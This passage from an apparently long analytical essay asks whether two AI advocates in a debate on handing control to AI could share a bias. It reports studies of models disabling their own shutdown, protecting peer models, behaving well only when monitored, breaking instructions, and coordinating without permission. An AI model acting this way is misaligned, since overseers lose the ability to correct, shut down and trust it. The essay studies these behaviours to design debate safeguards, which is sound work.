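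Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. The possibilities include role-playing, imitation of stories in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. The fictional company shared its name, OpenBrain, with the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario, so some models may have recognised the kind of story they were in. Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind found a model's efforts to protect *itself* almost vanished when language stressing the importance of its goal was removed from the prompt. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

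Later in 2026, researchers repeated part of the work with five of the eight models. They confirmed that the behaviour exists and generally increases with the quality of the relationship, but the size of the effect was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different figures when it reran that model.

The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, and kept the history of the relationship the same. The four models tested did not protect AI peers and human colleagues at significantly different rates. With about 50 runs in each condition, a single comparison could miss a difference of 10 or even 15 points, so the models could still modestly favor AI peers. But the result weakens the case that the original study showed strong loyalty among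 AI systems.

A model loyal to AI systems as a group would have a reason to favour them whichever side of the succession debate it argued. A model that dislikes seeing anyone dismissed or deleted would have no such reason, but that dislike could still affect its arguments on both sides. When arguing against a transfer, it might avoid recommending that officials shut down a faulty AI court, and when arguing for one, it might say little about the human judges who would lose their jobs. The assembly would then hear too little about the downsides of either option, and might drift towards a compromise in which nobody loses their place. That drift could be dangerous if shutting a system down were the only way to take its powers back, even though it wouldn't be a drift towards AI control as such.

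The presence of a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials on average when a peer was present, and in 1 per cent when none was. In a debate, an advocate's opponent is always a peer. If the organisers announced that they would retire the losing model, they would nearly recreate the experiment, and an advocate might hold back to save its opponent.

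Something like unauthorised cooperation has also happened outside such experiments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with each other without permission.

### Shared tastes and shared optimism

Two advocates could also lean the same way without wanting to protect anyone. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had language models choose between items on the basis of short texts, such as product descriptions and summaries of scientific papers. A person had written one text in each pair and a model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, had written the other. The models mostly chose the item with the model-written text. The researchers also had people make these choices, as a check on whether the model-written texts were simply better, and people favoured them less strongly. (The journal PNAS published the work in 2025. One of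 its co-authors is Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionist ideas.)

Laurito and colleagues worry that AI systems with this preference would discriminate against humans in general. In a debate on succession, both advocates might quote AI auditors' reports because those reports read better to them. This would raise trust in AI auditors even if neither advocate cared about that trust.

Using advocates from rival companies may not help, because both may favour model-written text regardless of which model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the same data by comparing how each model treated its own texts with how it treated other models' texts. It finds a general preference for model-written text but no detectable additional preference for a model's own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had earlier found that models used as evaluators do favour their own writing, so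 the answer may depend on the task.

Models may also trust algorithms more than their stated ratings suggest. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families. When asked directly, the models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When shown past predictions from both and asked to bet on one, they chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when its record was clearly worse. An assembly that interviewed its AI advocates about AI auditors could therefore get a reassuring answer that didn't predict how they would use evidence. However, the main results come from mid-2024 and include models as old as GPT-3.5, so today's advocates may behave differently.

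More recent evidence concerns optimism about AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) gave 11 models 100 open-ended requests for advice about investments, studies, careers and startups, each to be answered with a ranked list of five options. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. This may be good advice, since nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The researchers therefore also asked the models for estimates that could be checked against official records.

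Researchers matched 1,002 AI-related jobs in the United States with the same number of other jobs in the same occupations, states and industries, and asked 11 AI models to estimate the salaries. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0 per cent on average and the others by 3.5 per cent. The researchers then changed only the title in a job's description. An AI-related title raised the estimated salary by about 10 per cent, while real salaries in the matched pairs differed by less than 3 per cent. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI programmes award, relative to neighbouring computing programmes. All 11 models' estimates were skewed towards AI for both salaries and qualifications, although the gap in the salary test ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

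A model gains nothing when people overestimate the pay of machine learning engineers. The bias more likely comes from the large amount of enthusiastic writing about AI in the models' training text, which would make it a correlated error rather than a shared interest. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a survey by Bojic and colleagues in which models expressed more positive attitudes towards artificial general intelligence than people did. Enthusiastic training text might explain that too.

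A debate can leave an error uncorrected if both advocates share it, even when neither has a motive for it. Suppose AI judges would save a country's courts 100 million dollars a year, but both advocates start from an estimate of 110 million. The advocate for a transfer overstates this by 20 per cent and says 132 million, while the opponent understates it by 20 per cent and says 88 million. Someone who averages the two figures gets 110 million, which is still 10 million too high because the opposite distortions cancel out and leave the shared error.

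Some biases are specific to one company's models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examines how models treat negative news stories about seven AI companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and finds that some play down controversies about their own makers. If both advocates came from such a company, both might play down its faults. Using advocates from rival companies should help with this bias, because neither would have the same reason to protect the other's maker.

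### How often models make the same mistake

How much a second advocate adds depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

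Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities increase. Its measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy, since two models that are both nearly always right will often agree for that reason alone. The paper also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

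An assembly would presumably want the most capable advocates available, and these findings suggest that such advocates would share many blind spots. Choosing them from different companies should still help somewhat. The 60 per cent figure does not belong in the earlier calculation of how often two advocates miss the same objection, because it describes which wrong answer models choose when both have failed a multiple-choice question. Overlooking an argument in an open-ended debate is a different kind of failure, and an opponent with a strong incentive to attack may notice things that a model answering a quiz does not.

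If both advocates miss something, outsiders may find that easier to deal with than a hidden motive. An advocate that has overlooked a report should be willing to use it once somebody points it out. In peer-preservation experiments, by contrast, the models' behaviour often seems deliberate. In the replication, an AI system classified the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. It found that in 99 per cent of the cases in which Kimi broke its instructions, the reasoning acknowledged the conflict and offered a justification for going ahead.

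### Training to support human oversight

Developers are trying to build the opposite tendency. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and other companies train their models to follow instructions and avoid harm. If this training works, two advocates might share a commitment to human control. The models in Gundlach's evaluation rejected deals with rogue AIs, which is consistent with such a commitment.

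Such a commitment to human control would bias the debate, because both sides would undersell succession. Even people who consider that the safer mistake would have to admit that the verdict was partly a result of the training. The commitment would also leave many smaller questions open. For example, a model could sincerely want people to make the final decision and still think AI auditors are the best source of advice.

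Training might even create such an interest. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), who leads Microsoft's AI work, objects to the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values because it tells Claude that its moral status is uncertain and that its interests might carry weight. He expects a model trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and rights. He is also certain that AI systems are not conscious. Many philosophers would dispute this, but his prediction doesn't depend on it, because training could lead a model to argue for AI protections whether or not it felt anything. Kahn notes that the same document promises that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models. This might suggest to Claude that deletion is bad, although the document doesn't tell Claude to protect other models.

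It is unclear how deeply training shapes a model's goals. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* summarises the view of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, that current models such as Claude appear reasonably aligned but that nobody has solved the problem of ensuring aligned goals, as opposed to aligned behaviour that hides other goals. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, the type of misbehaviour changed during training while the total rate stayed about the same. The replication followed OLMo-3-7B, a small model with public checkpoints, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misbehaviour went from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1 per cent. Over the same stages, copying of weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, and behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. One small model can't establish a pattern, but a developer that had measured only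 the copying would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

A more sceptical view is that current models have few stable preferences to share. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families trade-offs specific to AI systems and varied the stakes. A model with a real aversion to an outcome should accept it less readily as it gets worse. Only four of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off type (8.3 per cent) met the study's standard for coherent preferences. A model whose answers are this inconsistent has no fixed aim to pursue through a long debate.

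That is probably the best reason to doubt that two of today's advocates would work towards the same hidden end. It applies less to the biases in taste and estimation, because those appear in what models choose and predict, and a model can have them without any aim. It also offers little assurance about later systems. Bentham's Bulldog wants stable preferences before any handover, so systems that met his criteria for receiving control would also be better able to have a shared interest.

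### What a study of actual debates would have to show

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have measured a skew shared by both sides in a debate on succession. Trabelsi and colleagues cite work by Slama and colleagues showing that a model's preferences can influence its advice, and Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. Both results make a shared skew plausible, but neither study involved two opponents who lean the same way on a question they weren't asked to debate.

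A study would need evidence whose true balance the researchers know. They could write 40 reports on past court inspections, 20 carried out by AI auditors and 20 by human inspectors, with ten successes and ten failures in each group. Two advocates would use these reports to debate a transfer, then switch sides. In half of the debates, the researchers would swap the labels, crediting the AI auditors' inspections to human inspectors and vice versa. Suppose both advocates mentioned successes in 70 per cent of their references to AI auditors and 50 per cent of their references to human inspectors. Better writing or more striking cases could not explain the gap, because every report appeared under both labels.

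The advocates might still have praised AI auditors because praise wins votes. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the advocates passed over more persuasive arguments. In the earlier contest, the flattering argument won only 2 points less support on the main question than the alternative. Measuring such a small difference would be expensive. If individual judges' reactions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, measuring it to within a point either way would take about 3,100 judges for each argument. AI judges would be far cheaper, but they might share the advocates' preferences.

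Next, the researchers could draw both advocates' attention to the failures they had left out. If the advocates then started using these failures, they had probably overlooked them before. If an advocate kept omitting them when it faced a human opponent, coordination with another AI system would be an unlikely explanation, and the advocate's own preference would be a more likely one. The same debates with human advocates on both sides would give a baseline, for the same reason that the peer-preservation experiments needed a human colleague. People may also prefer to quote AI auditors, for instance because the subject is new and the reports sound scientific.

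Finally, the skew would have to affect the judges, raising their trust in AI auditors whichever advocate won, even though the reports gave them no reason to trust AI auditors more than human inspectors. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with models from several companies, because if only one company's models showed the skew, the organisers could still choose at least one advocate from another company.

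## Ways to expose or weaken a skew common to both sides

Organisers who had to hold a debate on succession before anyone had measured a shared skew could still, as a precaution, change who argues, what the advocates must address and how much the verdict decides. The effect of each precaution depends on whether both sides leave out the same point because of a shared interest, collusion or correlated error.

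| Remedy | Shared interest | Collusion | Correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates from different developers | Helps only if their models want different things | Makes coordination harder | Helps a little |
| A human advocate | Removes the AI interest from that side | Makes coordination much harder | Probably helps |
| An advocate for "never" | Helps where its side gains by objecting | Adds someone who could break ranks | Little help if it is a similar model |
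| A human-written list of issues | Works for listed issues | Works for listed issues | Works for listed issues |
| A critic paid to find omissions | Works if the reward is large enough | Works if the reward is large enough | Works only if the critic notices |
| Swapping sides | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### Advocates from different developers

Using advocates from rival companies makes it harder for them to coordinate, because each has less reason to expect the other to choose as it does. In the earlier contest over support for succession and trust in AI investigators, each advocate gave trust a weight of λ. The λ needed for both to flatter AI auditors roughly tripled when the chance of their making the same choice fell from 90 to 75 per cent.

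Company names are a poor guide to whether two models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected on fewer than one item if their errors were independent. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

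The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. If two advocates' oversights were correlated to the same degree, and each missed a given objection 20 per cent of the time, both would miss it about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if their oversights were independent.

A benchmark of legal questions gives some reason to hope that debate can expose errors most models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3 per cent against 90.5). Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 chose the right answer. A vote loses that answer when too few models choose it, whereas in a debate a single advocate can argue for it, though the judges would still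 have to recognise that it was right.

Organisers could choose advocates by how they behave instead of who made them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that shared errors fell when a model that tended not to commit to an answer was paired with a decisive one, but not when the checker came from another model family. The experiment compared only six arrangements.

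Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use file compression to measure how similar models' answers are. Two models' answers share a lot of structure if they compress much better together than separately. The researchers compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar made about a tenth fewer errors by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

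That gain is modest and applies only to errors. Two models could write very differently and still both want AI systems to run the inquiry. Tieman and Markou also mention the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated and refusals were rare. Drexler points out that a single defector can ruin a collusive scheme, but that helps little if nobody defects.

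### Human advocates

A human advocate doesn't have whatever interest AI systems share, isn't a copy of the opposing advocate, and probably overlooks different things. But a human would probably lose to an AI opponent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat with a human or AI persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. They helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more.

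Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They remained 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

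The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when claims were false. Organisers of a mixed debate should therefore give both sides the same tight limits on length and speed, so that judges hear fewer claims and can check a larger share of them. However, participants in these conversations heard from only one persuader, and in a debate an opponent might expose the false claims.

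There is less evidence from direct contests. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI system that won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases, but an AI model judged the rounds.

Human advocates could also reintroduce the skew through their research. If both rely on AI systems to search a million-page archive, both may receive summaries that leave out the failures of AI auditors. Using human researchers instead would prevent this, but the advocates would then find less.

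People have their own shared interests, too. Two lawyers debating whether AI should take over the courts might both want courts to keep needing lawyers. If one advocate is human and the other is an AI, the judges may side with the human out of loyalty, or think a case is weaker because its advocate debates less well. If organisers can afford it, they could hold one debate between people and one between AI systems, and see which points come up in only one of them.

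### An advocate for delay or for never

A third advocate helps if its assigned side gives it a reason to criticise what the other two would praise. In the contest over succession and trust, replacing a critical argument about AI auditors with a flattering one reduced an advocate's support by 0.02 and raised trust by 0.15. An advocate for never transferring control stands to lose more support from flattery, because it must persuade the judges that even waiting for an inquiry is a mistake, and trust in the investigators makes the inquiry look worthwhile.

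Suppose this advocate loses 0.03 of support for each 0.10 of extra trust. It then loses 0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065 of support by using the flattering argument, so it will flatter only if λ is above 0.065 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.43. The threshold for the original two advocates was 0.133.

If AI systems will run the inquiry, an advocate for delay has the opposite incentive. Trust in the investigators makes waiting more attractive, so by the same figures flattery gains the advocate 0.045 − 0.02 = 0.025 of support. It would praise AI auditors even if it cared only about winning. Organisers who added such an advocate out of caution could therefore make the skew worse. They could instead appoint two advocates for delay, one proposing a human inquiry and the other an AI inquiry.

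Adding a third advocate also makes it possible for two of them to gain from a silence that hurts only the other. This can't happen when two advocates compete for a fixed reward, because one's gain is the other's loss. Judges may also dismiss good objections to the inquiry because the advocate raising them must also defend the extreme claim that no future evidence could justify a transfer.

### A list of issues that both sides must address

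AI systems are bad at noticing what a text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had AI judges check the notes against transcripts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

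Rewording the instructions and letting several judges vote did not solve the problem. Results improved when the system listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.2 per cent of complete notes. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

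The organisers of a debate on succession could write the list of issues themselves before appointing the advocates. They could invite suggestions from court staff, unions, and supporters and opponents of succession. For a debate on transferring the courts to AI, the list might include who will run the inquiry and who wrote its tests, which companies would profit, and how often officials have tried and failed to overrule an AI system. Each advocate would have to answer every item, even when the honest answer hurt its case. Ordinary debate instructions would conflict with this requirement. In their experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues told the debaters that winning was the primary objective and forbade them to concede.

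The list works against all three causes of silence because advocates have to discuss every listed issue, whatever their reasons for avoiding it. It doesn't help with issues left off the list. If the people writing the list ask an AI system for a first draft, that draft could leave out the same issues the advocates do.

An advocate could also give an answer that satisfies the rules but tells the judges little. It might state that officials can overrule the AI courts, which is true, but omit that most attempts have failed. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in their fact-by-fact check. When they removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere in the note, neither of their methods reliably detected the removal. A list should therefore ask for specific figures and records where possible.

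### Paying for omissions

Organisers could also reward anyone who points out something important that both sides have left out. Suppose an advocate knows that the AI investigators helped to write their own tests. Revealing this would gain it 0.03 on the main verdict but lower the judges' trust in AI investigators by 0.20. If it gives that trust a weight of λ = 0.5, the loss counts as 0.10. Speaking up would then leave it 0.07 worse off, so it would need a reward above 0.07 to do so.

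A separate critic with no assigned side doesn't get the 0.03. If it has the same interest as the advocates, it needs a reward of more than 0.10. The organisers can't calculate the right amount because they won't know λ. They could set the reward high, but that also attracts trivial complaints.

The judges, or whoever decides on the reward, must also recognise a real omission when the advocate points it out. If they confirm only half of the real omissions, the advocate risks the full 0.07 for an even chance of the reward, so the reward must exceed 0.14. If they confirm a quarter, it must exceed 0.28.

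False alarms could be as troublesome as missed omissions. If a critic had the same success rate as the better of Fox and colleagues' methods, about 86 per cent of its warnings would be justified when half of all debates contained a serious omission, but only about 40 per cent when one in ten did. A critic rewarded for complaints could also learn to complain about everything, as DeepMind's did when it attacked correct solutions. Penalising rejected complaints would discourage this, but it would also discourage the critic from reporting a serious concern supported by weak evidence.

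The advocates should probably not be eligible for the reward for finding omissions, because they could leave out something important at the start and then take turns to "discover" it. The organisers could pay only outside critics, and penalise an advocate if its search logs contain the missing material. They could also open the reward to the public. A critic with the same training as the advocates may have the same blind spots, and a reward won't remove them. A member of the public, such as a retired court clerk, might spot the omission immediately.

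### Comparing AI and human debates

Swapping the models' sides cancels out differences in skill, but it doesn't remove a skew they share. Changing the pairings is more informative. Suppose model A flatters AI auditors and model B doesn't. In the invented contest, trust would end at 0.60 when A debated a copy of itself, 0.45 when A debated B, and 0.30 when B debated a copy of itself. Organisers would then know that the two models behaved differently. If trust ended at 0.60 in all three pairings, they would need a comparison with something other than these two models.

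Debates between human advocates could provide a baseline for detecting a skew that both AI advocates share. Researchers would randomly assign judges to hear either two AI advocates or two human ones, all with the same evidence and length limits. Before and after the debate, they would ask the judges about matters that the verdict doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should run inquiries or deserve legal protection. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is a good model because it used ratings from 0 to 100, random assignment, and a control group that chatted about something unrelated.

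The number of judges needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

where SD is the standard deviation of the judges' ratings. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 25, n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25, or about 392.

| Difference to detect (points) | Standard deviation | Judges per group |
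|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 98 |
| 5 | 25 | 392 |
| 5 | 20 | 251 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 1,568 |

Adjusting for the ratings from before the debate can reduce these numbers. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, 392 falls to about 200. But judges who read the same transcript tend to react alike, which increases the numbers needed. If 20 judges read each transcript, and 5 per cent of the variation in their ratings comes from which transcript they read, 392 rises to about 764. The researchers should also name their main question in advance, because testing ten unrelated questions at the 5 per cent level gives them a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one difference by luck.

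If the test finds that trust in AI investigators ends 5 points higher after the AI debates than after the human ones, that would be evidence that AI advocates influence judges differently from human advocates, but it would not show why. The AI advocates might aim to give AI systems more authority, or they might have learned from the same enthusiastic articles about AI. They might also make more claims, so both groups need the same limits.

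Even a perfect record of what the advocates did would leave their aims uncertain. Jørgensen and colleagues point to a classic result from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In general, nobody can work out a system's goal from its behaviour alone, because many goals would lead to the same actions. The organisers may not need to know the motive to correct the influence, though knowing it would help them choose the remedy.

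Human advocates are not a neutral baseline either. The 5-point gap would also appear if AI advocates described the AI auditors fairly and human advocates disparaged them, perhaps because the auditors threatened the human advocates' jobs. If both groups flattered the auditors equally, the test would show no gap. Adding a third group of judges, who read balanced evidence and hear no advocates, could help. If this group ended up trusting the auditors as much as the judges who heard human advocates did, the AI advocates would be the more likely source of the gap.

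### A check for steady drift

Holland and colleagues propose a way to catch the slight, steady nudges that a debater in their formal protocol can give to its reported probabilities. The opponent can challenge the average error over the last W reports, as well as any single report. The judge then obtains human answers for all W reports and compares each answer with the report. Averaging cancels most of the honest random error, so a steady nudge stands out. The smallest detectable nudge shrinks with the square root of W, so a window four times as long catches nudges half as large. Catching the largest nudge covered by their earlier guarantee, about 0.04 of a percentage point, takes a window of 256 reports. They prove that an accurate reporter defending a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while one that nudges by more than the detectable amount wins less than 1 per cent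 of the time.

The proof assumes that the opponent is honest. This is a serious limitation here because two advocates with a shared interest might both like the nudge, and then neither would challenge it. Organisers could give the right to challenge to someone else, or run the check at random.

With the constants in the proof, the judge also needs tens of millions of sampled answers for every report in the window that depends on human judgement. The check catches only errors that go in the same direction, so a reporter could avoid detection by shifting its reports up and down in a prearranged pattern. Some arguments also have no human answer to compare them with. For example, nobody can say exactly how much emphasis an honest speech should give to AI auditors' failures.

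The underlying idea is still useful for ordinary speeches if the organisers know the true record. Suppose AI auditors succeeded in half of their inspections. An advocate who mentions ten inspections, seven of them successes, gives little cause for suspicion, since a random selection of ten would include at least seven successes about 17 per cent of the time. If the two advocates together mention 40 inspections, 28 of them successes, there is more cause, since a random selection of 40 would include at least 28 successes less than 1 per cent of the time. A clerk could count these without either advocate's cooperation. The count doesn't show that the advocates wanted to help AI auditors, because they may have chosen successes that supported their own side.

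### How much a verdict should decide

Even a combination of these remedies could miss a skew, so organisers should also limit the damage a mistaken verdict can do. The simplest way is to make the verdict advisory. This protects the assembly only if members can disagree with the advice in practice, unlike the Oversight Committee in Kokotajlo's example, which approved everything after patient explanation. Members could write down their votes and reasons before hearing the verdict, then publicly explain any change of mind.

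Repeated hearings would show whether a verdict lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An assembly that votes the day after a debate would be acting on opinions that might mostly fade within a year. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so the assembly would need a new debate as well as a pause.

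Suppose a single hearing has a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad transfer, and the assembly requires approval at two hearings. If the hearings' errors are independent, both approve a bad transfer 4 per cent of the time. If every available advocate has the same skew, the errors may be strongly correlated, and at a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12 per cent. Requiring two approvals also blocks some good transfers. If each hearing approves a good transfer 80 per cent of the time and the hearings are independent, both approve it 64 per cent of the time. New judges and a different mix of human and AI advocates would make the second hearing more useful.

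The assembly could also replace the verdict with an agreed list of the claims both sides accept and the claims they dispute. Its members would normally treat the accepted claims as settled and concentrate on the disputed ones. But if the advocates might share a skew, outside checkers should begin with the accepted claims, because no advocate has had a reason to test them. These could easily include the claim that AI auditors are reliable.

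An assembly that still wants a verdict could demand stronger proof for an option that it can't undo. In the earlier example, where the assembly could first hold an inquiry at a cost of 5, transferring control at once was the best choice only if the chance of good successors was above about 92 per cent. The assembly could use that figure as the standard of proof for an immediate, permanent transfer. It could approve a pilot scheme in a few courts on much weaker evidence, because it could end the scheme at any time.

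Supporters of succession could object that this prejudges the case, because the assembly would be treating human control as the safe default when that is part of what the debate is about. If Shiller is right that artificial minds could live much better lives than ours, every year of delay is a loss. Some refusals might also be permanent, for example if humanity destroyed itself while waiting.

The reply is that the burden should depend on what the assembly can undo, whichever side benefits. A permanent transfer should face a high burden because people can't reconsider it at the next hearing, as they could a refusal. A permanent constitutional ban on succession should face a high burden for the same reason. The burden should also account for the loss from delay. If that loss is 30 instead of 5, the burden for an immediate transfer falls from 92 to about 79 per cent, and supporters are free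 to argue for the higher figure.

This only partly answers the charge of favouritism, because the burden also depends on how bad the assembly thinks a bad succession would be, and the two sides disagree about that too. The assembly should therefore set these values before the debate and publish them, so that both advocates can challenge them in front of the judges.
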